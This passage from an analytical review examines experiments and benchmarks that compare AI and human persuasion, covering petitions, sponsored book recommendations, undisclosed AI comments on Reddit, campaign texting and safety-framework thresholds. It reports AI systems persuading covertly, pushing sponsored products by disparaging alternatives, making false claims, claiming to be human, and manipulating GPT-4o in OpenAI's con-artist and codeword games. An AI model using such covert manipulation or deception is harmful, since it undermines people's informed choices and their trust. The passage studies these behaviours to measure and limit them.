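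The ban on pasting prepared text similarly handicapped humans. A debater who had researched an issue for a week could have written strong paragraphs in advance, and people who campaign by text message often work from scripts. Allowing pasting would have made the human groups faster and probably more persuasive. The tie under throughput limits suggests that the gain could be substantial, though prepared paragraphs would answer a particular persuadee's objections less well than an AI system can. The ban makes sense for measuring what people can compose during a conversation, but less sense for predicting how an organised campaign would do against an AI system.

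The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective because of the existing relationship. The anonymous chats removed that advantage by design. This is appropriate for comparing ability, but a person trying to convince her brother can draw on a relationship that none of the 295 human persuaders had.

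Another concern is that the people being persuaded were paid about £12 an hour, and the software screened out those who did not engage. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who points out that people outside the experiments can decline to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

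Paying participants may have increased the AI system's lead over human persuaders. Someone who is paid to read may work through a dense reply with five statistics in it, while an unpaid reader might skip it. If so, payment helps the AI system more, because it wrote more than the humans did. The experiments don't test this effect, which could matter as much as the difference between text and speech.

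Hackenburg and colleagues concede that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers. To match AI in this format, such a group would need to be about three points more persuasive than coached champions. That would be a considerable achievement, since the gap is larger than the one between selected laypeople and coached debaters. But the canvassers' modest result shows that a profession's performance is hard to predict from its reputation.

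Linch accepts that AI robustly beat experts in these experiments but places its overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. The two judgments are compatible because the experiments measured one-off text conversations, while Linch's definition also includes building relationships, attracting attention, mass persuasion and deception. Linch gives more weight to the apparently limited influence of AI persuasion in the wider world so far than to the experiments. This is weak evidence about ability, since a persuasive system has little influence if few people use it to persuade.

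No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with expert humans. In the closest study, by Belluzzo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 roughly tied with experienced debaters. That was an older model, and raters judged who had won instead of taking part in the conversation, so the tie neither confirms nor contradicts AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can recalculate AI's lead. They withheld the conversations because these often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model, which means others can't recount the claims the persuaders made.

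## Behaviour, exposure and deployed AI systems outside the survey

In most AI experiments so far, researchers paid people to take part and then asked for their opinions. A campaign or a company usually wants people to do something, and it has to get their attention first. An effect measured in a paid conversation can therefore be smaller in ordinary life, because few people listen and some of those who change their minds never act.

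### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI systems could get people to sign real petitions. In two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI system about one of eight petitions, assigned at random, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The AI system was instructed to get the participant to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group instead chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic such as recycling.

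The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed all of these steps.

| Outcome | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
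| Sent charity money to the petition's organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click, up to 100 | +2.3 | – |

AI conversations can clearly change what people do, at least when the action is easy and immediately available. The effects on more demanding actions were small. Participants gave up 8p more of their own bonus on average, and the extra clicks raised about 7p each. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. Claude had a much larger effect on donations in the Save the Children test.

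The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because with so few conditions the 95% intervals would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, and noise in the estimated effects pushes both correlations towards zero.

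The effects of individual prompts are more informative. In the first experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts. Signing rose by 12 points with the facts prompt and by 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the facts prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, this is good evidence that the best way to change someone's view is not always the best way to get them to act. The choice of strategy still mattered less than having the conversation at all, since every strategy increased signing by at least 16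 points.

One explanation is that signing depends mostly on people who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A long-time supporter of voting reform may need only a reminder and a link, whereas a sceptic can move ten points towards reform and still be far from signing. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the difference did not arise because supporters had little room to move up the attitude scale.

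This result is hard to reconcile with the review of 317 studies described earlier, in which attitudes were a good guide to which messages change behaviour. The conversations here ended with an immediate request to act, which may have given planning and similar techniques an advantage they would lack in a leaflet. In such conversations, the persuader who changes attitudes more may not change behaviour more. AI's lead over champion debaters was measured on attitudes, with models instructed to supply facts, and nobody measured what the persuadees did afterwards.

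### Steering the choice of a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 books to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked one of five language models for recommendations.

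| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

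Compared with the search page, the promoting chatbot changed the choice of about half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (38.8/77.6). This persuasion rate is far above those of Coughlin or Fox News, but the participants had much less reason to resist, because most of them probably didn't mind much which book they got. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of their book, about two-thirds took it, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

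The chatbot was also the participants' main source of information, whereas a voter deciding about a well-known candidate has many others. It used 67 more words on average to describe sponsored books than other books, and it often added caveats to its descriptions of the other books. Criticising or neglecting the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book did, though the researchers did not randomise these tactics.

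The share of people who kept their book did not differ detectably between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of conviction, because people who had given in to pressure would have taken the dollar, but the result would be the same if participants were indifferent between books. Either way, the chatbot redirected demand without measurably increasing it. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a promoting chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group.

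The labels were associated with a 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices, with an interval from roughly −12.5 to +1, so they may have reduced these choices considerably. Even so, more than half of those who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. The researchers tested the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, on different people, which may also have affected the difference. The experiment had no human salespeople, so it cannot show whether a good bookseller would have been as persuasive.

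### Reach and persuasiveness

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Outside them, the number of minds a message changes is

people reached × effect per person reached

and Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that the first term varies far more than the second. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. Highly persuasive content is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average.

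Suppose one message persuades 2% of the 100,000 people it reaches, and another persuades 6% of 10,000. The first persuades 2,000 people and the second 600, although the second is three times as persuasive. To match the first with its audience of 10,000, the second would have to persuade 20% of the people it reaches.

The measured differences in persuasiveness fit this argument. In the archive of campaign advertisements, an ad one standard deviation above average was about 50% more effective than an average ad. AI systems were a little under twice as persuasive as professional canvassers on policy, so the canvassers could have matched their total effect by talking to twice as many people.

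Attention is also hard to gain through clever presentation. Coppock notes that researchers know much less about getting people to look at a message than about its effect once they have seen it. PoliSciData describes a field experiment in which political postcards with scratch-off panels meant to catch the eye changed attitudes no more than ordinary postcards did.

Multiplying reach by an average effect can mislead if the two are related. A post that spreads widely among people who already agree with it has a large audience but few people left to persuade. Persuasiveness also matters more when reach is fixed, such as when a campaign has 10,000 phone numbers and can't get more.

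### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to estimate the cost of persuading a voter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They treat persuasion as two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore the cost of reaching one person divided by the effect on that person.

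Two survey experiments with 10,417 responses in total measured the second step. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive. Each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

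For the first step, the researchers paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. The researchers also tried offering people a dollar to talk, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
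| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment, through Meta advertisements | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The journal version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The ranking depends heavily on how much of each survey effect remains outside the survey. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The hundredfold reduction that Hewitt and colleagues found for television advertising supports the lower figure. But Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they counted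 anyone who sent a single message as having had a conversation, and they found people recruited through Meta less engaged than those recruited through Prolific. If the chatbot kept half its effect, it would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter.

These estimates therefore can't show which method is cheaper. A "persuaded voter" here also means one more supporter of a policy, not one more vote for a candidate. Field experiments on human campaigning have found that votes in general elections are much harder to change.

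The breakdown of the chatbot's cost is more reliable than the comparison. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all of the $3.68 was spent finding someone willing to talk. Finding many more people would be difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 (under 1%) sent at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 American users, and if the chatbot talked to all of them, it would persuade about 5,500.

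### Cheap and repeated conversations

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI makes political content cheap to produce, but that the cost of production was not the main obstacle to persuasion. They expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and public opinion to remain hard to change durably on a large scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* makes a similar case from the 2024 elections, in which generative AI did not have the large effects many had predicted. This evidence covers only what campaigns did with the systems of 2024, so it can't rule out larger effects from better systems or wider use.

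The main argument against their view is that people increasingly start conversations with AI systems themselves. Chen and his colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Reaching a user who opens the conversation costs nothing extra. With the other assumptions unchanged, the only cost per persuaded voter is then that of running the model, which is 5 cents divided by 5%, or $1.

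A campaign that has to text strangers can't get this price, but the company that runs a popular chatbot could, as could a government that controls the company. Nyhan and his colleagues partly agree, since they name state control over AI development as one of the ways AI could affect politics most. The opportunity already exists in shopping, where people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation are already listening. Salvi and his colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products.

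Repetition could also increase the total. Suppose every conversation moves a person by d points and a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. After many conversations, the effect immediately after each one settles at

d / (1 − r)

If each monthly conversation adds 5 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the cumulative effect eventually levels off at 8.3 points just after each conversation and falls to 3.3 just before the next. Weekly conversations would have a larger effect because less of it would fade between them.

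The formula assumes that the tenth conversation persuades people as well as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate over repeated exposure. People might come to trust a chatbot they use every day, as Chen and his colleagues expect, or they might learn to discount what it says, as quiz takers seem to have done within ten questions when Claude misled them. An experiment lasting several months, in which participants start the conversations themselves, would help settle this.

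### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the researchers' AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

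For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. One of three versions of the system, chosen at random, replied to each post. The first used only the post. The second also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The third was a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

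| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, also using guessed personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Forum users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison between the three AI versions is randomised, and its result matches the larger paid experiments in that personal information adds little. The comparison with people is much weaker. The 3% covers all direct replies by users, who chose which posts to answer and may have spent only a minute on each reply, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates.

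The researchers also discarded 583 posts, more than half of the total, because they had since disappeared from the forum. Even if none of those posts had produced a delta, the first two rates would fall to about 8%, still well above 3%. The AI system therefore probably did better than the typical commenter, but the size of its lead is unclear.

A delta is better evidence than a rating because the author publicly concedes something, but it doesn't show how far the author's view moved or whether the change lasted. The forum's users come to have their views challenged, so the experiment avoided the problem of getting people's attention, which limits most campaigns.

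The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum when the study ended. When they did, in spring 2025, moderators and users objected that nobody had consented, and the researchers decided not to publish the full results.

### AI text conversations in the 2026 campaigns

A congressional candidate in Pennsylvania used a conversational AI robocaller in 2023, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). By the 2026 midterms, several firms were selling AI systems that hold text conversations with voters. This is still a minority use. The American Association of Political Consultants (2026) surveyed its members and found that most used AI for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

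Campaigns typically send a short first message, and the AI system takes over if the voter answers. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting firm Convos, told KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026) that the firm had worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was about halfway to its 2026 target of more than 100.

Most of the published numbers come from the sellers and measure how many people reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. He had earlier told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond, which may include replies that never became conversations. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, reported a rate similar to the lower figure, with about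 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

Even if Vector's numbers are right, the effect appears modest. If its 35,000 conversations had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and his colleagues assumed, 3 million texts would have produced about 1,750 new supporters of a policy. On the same team's assumptions, a video advertisement would do as much by reaching 3.5 million people. Voters who answer a political text may also be unusually interested in politics or already sympathetic, in which case the conversations might be more useful for increasing turnout than for changing minds.

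Vector says it has trained its system in deep canvassing, the listening technique that did worse than a basic prompt in the experiments with 19 models. Convos scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, based on the conversation. The score may help a campaign decide whom to call, but a high score can't show that the AI system increased the voter's support.

Some people in the texting business doubt that AI will improve the results. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that campaigns had overused texts until they stopped working well, and that improving a channel people already hate was not the best use of AI. Nathan Rifkin of the progressive firm Scale to Win worried about false or offensive statements in a candidate's voice. Disclosing the use of AI, which California and North Dakota require, may not reduce persuasion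 much among voters who talk with the chatbot. Chen and his colleagues found no difference in persuasion between a chatbot that called itself an AI and one that claimed to be human, although a voter can ignore a text more easily than a paid participant can leave a survey.

None of these figures comes from an independent field trial with a control group. A trial that texted a random half of a voter list and compared how the two halves voted would be very imprecise. If 1.2% of recipients have a conversation and it moves 5% of them, the average effect on the list is 0.06 percentage points, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 11 million people in each half. A trial could instead send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign half of those who reply to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one. It would then need about 1,600 people in each group whose later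 choices the researchers could observe, a number that Vector's claimed 35,000 conversations would easily supply.

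## Building a benchmark that compares AI persuasion with human persuasion

A benchmark is a standard test that developers can repeat on each new AI model to compare scores over time. Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to answer a particular question once, with persuaders and issues that suited it. To compare AI with people, benchmark designers have to decide which people to include, what conditions they work under, and what counts as success. The tests developers run before releasing a model rarely specify all three, and some involve no people.

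### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on a model released in January 2025, describes four persuasion tests:

| Test | What the model does | What OpenAI scores | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Replies to a forum post | How often its reply gets a higher rating than a human's | Persuasive replies by forum users | 80–90% for o3-mini, GPT-4o and o1 |
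| Parallel generation | Writes a short political message for social media | How often readers find it more persuasive than another model's | None | o1 did best, at 53.3% |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist who wants money from GPT-4o | How often GPT-4o pays, and how much | None | o3-mini got a payment 79% of the time and 9% of the money |
| MakeMeSay | Steers GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword | How often it succeeds unnoticed | None | o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time |

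The o3-mini results for the two games come from a version without OpenAI's safety measures, so they measure what the model could do rather than how it would behave for its users.

Only the ChangeMyView test has a human baseline. It uses posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Evaluators read a post and one reply, written by a model or a forum user, and rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI uses 3,000 of these ratings to estimate the probability that a random model reply scores higher than a random human reply, and calls this probability the model's percentile relative to humans.

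The human replies are better than typical forum comments, because OpenAI picked ones that were already persuasive. But people wrote them for the original poster, not for the evaluators, so a reply that won the poster over by addressing a private worry might not impress anyone else. Ratings are also a poor measure of whether views changed. Since the posts are public, a model may have read the successful replies during training.

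The word "percentile" is also misleading. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini does not outperform top human writers, and it reserves "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th percentile. Suppose every human reply deserves a 3, every model reply deserves a 4, and single ratings vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.8. The model is then better than every human writer, but its reply gets the higher rating only about 81% of the time, so its "percentile" is about 81. Averaging five ratings of each reply would raise that to about 98, even though the replies are the same. A score of 80–90% therefore can't show whether a model is better than the best writers.

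### AI persuadees and AI judges

In MakeMePay, GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. The model under test is instructed to manipulate GPT-4o into paying. Over 1,000 conversations, o3-mini got a payment 79% of the time, but the payments averaged only about $11, so it collected about 9% of the available money. o3-mini looks skilled at manipulation if judged only by how often it was paid, but poor at it if judged only by the share of money it collected. GPT-4o also has no real use for the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away.

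In MakeMeSay, the model wins if GPT-4o says a codeword such as "crate" or "exhausted" and cannot guess afterwards what the word was. The score doesn't account for how often GPT-4o would have said "exhausted" anyway, which a control group of ordinary conversations would show. Getting someone to use a word is also quite different from changing what they believe.

High scores in these games show that a model can manipulate GPT-4o, but not that it can manipulate people, or that it does so better than a human con artist. OpenAI could let people play the con artist, but this would only compare how well humans and models fool GPT-4o.

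Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 persuasion test by having models judge the arguments, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments. The company suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or understand social situations too poorly to judge. Newer models may do better, but Gemini's verdicts on DeepDebater suggest that a good AI judge can still reward dense evidence more than persuasiveness.

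A developer can cheaply run a million conversations with simulated persuadees, enough to make sampling noise negligible. However, these conversations only measure how persuasive a model is to another model. If models' effects on simulated and real persuadees correlated at 0.3, unlimited simulated conversations would correctly identify which of two models is more persuasive to real people only about 60% of the time.

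A developer could measure that correlation. If models' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, as they did in the 2024 experiment with 24 models, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 1,600 human conversations per model, or 32,000 for twenty models. At 14 minutes each and £12 an hour, paying the persuadees would cost about £90,000. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have to repeat the measurement from time to time, because a simulation that works for today's models may not work for later ones.

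### Tests with human participants

Anthropic's 2024 test measured how much people changed their views after reading an argument, with untrained writers as the human baseline. A high score therefore shows that a model's short essays can match those of ordinary people. Only three people read each argument, which is enough to compare models across many arguments but far too few to tell which individual arguments were persuasive.

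This matters because Anthropic published the data and others have trained models on it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on Anthropic's collection of arguments. In a further stage, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim whose effects on readers differed by more than two points on the seven-point scale, and trained the model to prefer the more successful one.

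Dalmiere and colleagues tested the models on 835 Americans, who gave their views on ten political issues before and after reading either neutral text or texts by one of the models. Training on the arguments made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations than training on conspiracy websites alone. The training stage that used pairs of arguments added almost nothing (0.03), perhaps because many of the "better" arguments had been read by more persuadable people. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral text, although with about 167 people per group the experiment could have missed a small effect. The study did not compare the models with human writers, so it can show which kind of training helps but not whether a model is more persuasive than a person.

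Google DeepMind (2026) measures manipulative efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how far a model changes people's minds when it tries to manipulate them, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics. Participants state their attitude, and the researchers randomly assign them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a group without AI. Afterwards, the researchers measure their attitudes again and give them an opportunity to act. A model does well if it changes people more than the non-AI condition does. This is evidence about human persuasive ability only if skilled people were trying to persuade the non-AI group.

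The experiments with debaters and canvassers come closest to a full comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded them, and several members of the team work there.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they monitor and what precautions they will take. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and rated each from low to critical.

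The human baseline directly affected these ratings. OpenAI rated o3-mini "medium" rather than "high" for persuasion because its arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones but did not outperform those of top human writers. The medium rating led to closer monitoring for influence operations and political misuse, so a weakness in the percentile test also weakened the basis for a safety decision.

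Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it studies but does not yet formally track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

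Handling persuasion through usage rules is defensible, since a company can ban political campaigning without knowing how good its model would be at it. But somebody still has to measure whether models are becoming more persuasive. Fortune also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised the new framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. His criticism applies strongly to persuasion, because testing only the released model would miss gains like the one in the 2025 experiments, where a method for choosing the most promising reply raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 to 9 points.

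Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The reported reasons do not concern persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A company representative told Axios that Google's new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

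Google calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It recommends security that protects the model from theft by insiders and non-state groups. Google considers stronger measures too burdensome because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society has ways of defending itself.

"Additional" harm here means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. That baseline includes human persuaders, so comparing models with people is relevant, but being more persuasive than people is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the level. A model no better than an average canvasser could do a lot of harm by holding ten million conversations for someone who could never have hired enough canvassers, while a model that beats champion debaters might add little harm where its users can't get anyone to listen. A test for this threshold should therefore report how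 persuasive each persuader is, how many conversations it can hold, and what each conversation costs.

### Choosing the people and the issues

"Human-level persuasion" means little unless the humans are specified. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over random laypeople and roughly half that over elite debaters. A benchmark should include ordinary people, professionals from a relevant trade and people selected for measured success, and report each group's pay, preparation and practice. People selected through a tournament must be scored again on new conversations, because their tournament scores overstate their ability. The experiments' tournament for selecting laypeople had 1,154 entrants and 9,475 conversations, and none of those conversations counted in the later comparison with AI.

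People and AI systems should also have the same chance to learn what works. Before their first experiment, the elite debaters practised on real persuadees without finding out how persuasive they had been. The AI systems followed the strategy that had worked best in experiments on tens of thousands of people. A benchmark should either give human persuaders feedback on their results from the start, as the coaching tool later did for the debaters, or give the AI system a prompt that nobody has tuned on persuadees.

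Each group also needs enough persuaders. If k persuaders hold N conversations between them, their average effect has a variance of

σ²/N + τ²/k

where σ is the standard deviation of single outcomes and τ is the between-persuader standard deviation. Suppose a group holds 1,000 conversations, with σ at 20 points and τ at 1.8, the spread estimated for selected laypeople. With five persuaders the standard error is about 1.0 point, and with 50 it is about 0.7. More conversations by the same five people would never reduce it below 0.8. For the same reason, a benchmark should report each AI model separately, since an average over six models describes none of them.

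A benchmark also needs many issues. AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy proposals, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, or about 1.7 after removing chance variation. An estimate of AI's average lead based on one issue could easily be off by a couple of points, however many people took part. With ten issues, the typical error falls to about 0.5 points, and with fifty to about 0.25.

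This calculation assumes that the issues are a random sample, but the debaters voted for the ten they expected to argue most persuasively. That is a good way to give human experts their best chance. A benchmark also needs issues drawn at random from a public list, such as bills before a parliament. It should draw new issues for each round, so that developers can't train on them, and repeat a few old ones to link the scores across rounds. Kornilova and colleagues describe a version of their model that estimates an argument's difficulty from features of its text, which could help balance new rounds against old ones.

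The audience's starting views also affect the result. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, but 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Two benchmarks that test the same persuaders could therefore give different results because one recruited an audience that agreed more at the start. Organisers should set the mix of initial attitudes in advance, or report AI's lead at specified levels of initial agreement.

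### Control, speed and speech

Human and AI persuaders should share a control group, with persuadees randomly assigned to all groups during the same hours. An error in the control group's average cancels out of the difference between the AI and human effects, but it changes their ratio. If the true effects are 12.9 and 8.3 points and the control group's average is off by up to 2 points in either direction, the difference stays at 4.6 points but the ratio can range from 1.45 to 1.73.

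Every comparison should run once at natural speed and once at matched speed. In the first experiment, AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Natural speed shows what happens when someone uses the AI system as it is, and matched speed shows how well each side uses the same number of words. Varying reply length and delay independently would also show which of the two matters. At natural speed, human persuaders should be free to paste prepared paragraphs and to type while the other person is typing, neither of which Hackenburg and colleagues allowed.

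A spoken version could use telephone calls. Persuadees would often recognise a synthetic voice, so some calls should pass both the human and AI persuaders' speech through the same voice software. This would hide which persuaders are machines but also remove some of a good speaker's tone and timing. The organisers therefore also need calls with natural voices, and the difference between the two versions would give a rough estimate of how much the voice contributes to persuasion.

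### Actions, accuracy and later follow-up

The outcomes should include an action that requires a real sacrifice, such as giving away one's own money. A benchmark should report both the share of people who act and the amount they give, because MakeMePay shows that these two measures can create very different impressions. The persuaders should also know in advance that the action is the goal, because the strategies that change attitudes most are not always the ones that get people to act.

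The benchmark should score accuracy separately from persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, persuadees who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more suspicious that their partner was dishonest (a correlation of 0.05). The benchmark therefore can't rely on persuadees to penalise invented evidence. Without fact-checking, a developer could raise its model's score by letting the model make things up.

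A later follow-up can give a different result. Claude's lead over the canvassers in donations was 14.7 percentage points right after the conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and again let them donate it. Claude's lead was then 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 of the 4,055 persuadees (69%) answered the follow-up survey. People building a benchmark can expect similar losses and should recruit enough participants to allow for them.

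The organisers should also preregister the main analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues report AI's lead over elite debaters as 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another, which estimates AI's effect separately for each experiment. Both are reasonable, but a developer who could choose between them after seeing the results could report a lead 1.4 points larger.

### People who secretly use AI

A human baseline measures human persuasion only if the persuaders write their own messages. With £1,000 bonuses on offer, some might ask a chatbot for help. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting for this reason, but persuaders could still retype a chatbot's answer from their phones.

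If people in the human groups retype a chatbot's messages without being detected, AI's lead will look smaller than it is, especially over the less persuasive groups. An AI system limited to human length and speed had an effect of about 9.7 points, while random laypeople had an effect of 4.7. If the laypeople retyped messages from an equally persuasive chatbot in a fifth of their conversations, their group's effect would rise to 5.7 and AI's lead would shrink by one point. The same amount of cheating would add only about 0.3 points to the elite debaters' effect, because they were already nearly as persuasive as the limited AI system.

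Participants who secretly use AI could also distort comparisons over time, since "ordinary people" would seem to get more persuasive from one round to the next as AI use spreads. To limit this, some sessions should take place in a supervised room. People who openly use AI should form a separate group, since many campaigns would work that way. Anthropic noted in 2024 that it had not tested arguments that a model wrote and a person edited.

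Persuadees might use AI too, by having a chatbot write their side of the conversation or fill in the whole survey. A screening test for engagement may not catch this, because a chatbot writes attentive replies. Suppose AI persuaders have a true lead of 4.6 points over human persuaders, but a tenth of the persuadees are AI systems. If these systems never change their answers, the measured lead falls to 4.1. If they read every word of a long message and give in easily, so that AI persuaders move them by 30 points and humans by 15, the measured lead rises to 5.6. Organisers can't correct for this without knowing how such respondents behave.

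Supervised sessions would also help here, but only with large samples. With 1,000 conversations per group both online and in the supervised room, the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if the contamination changed AI's lead by at least about 3.5 points. Checking respondents' identity and holding some conversations by live voice would probably do more to keep AI systems out.

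### One result on several scales

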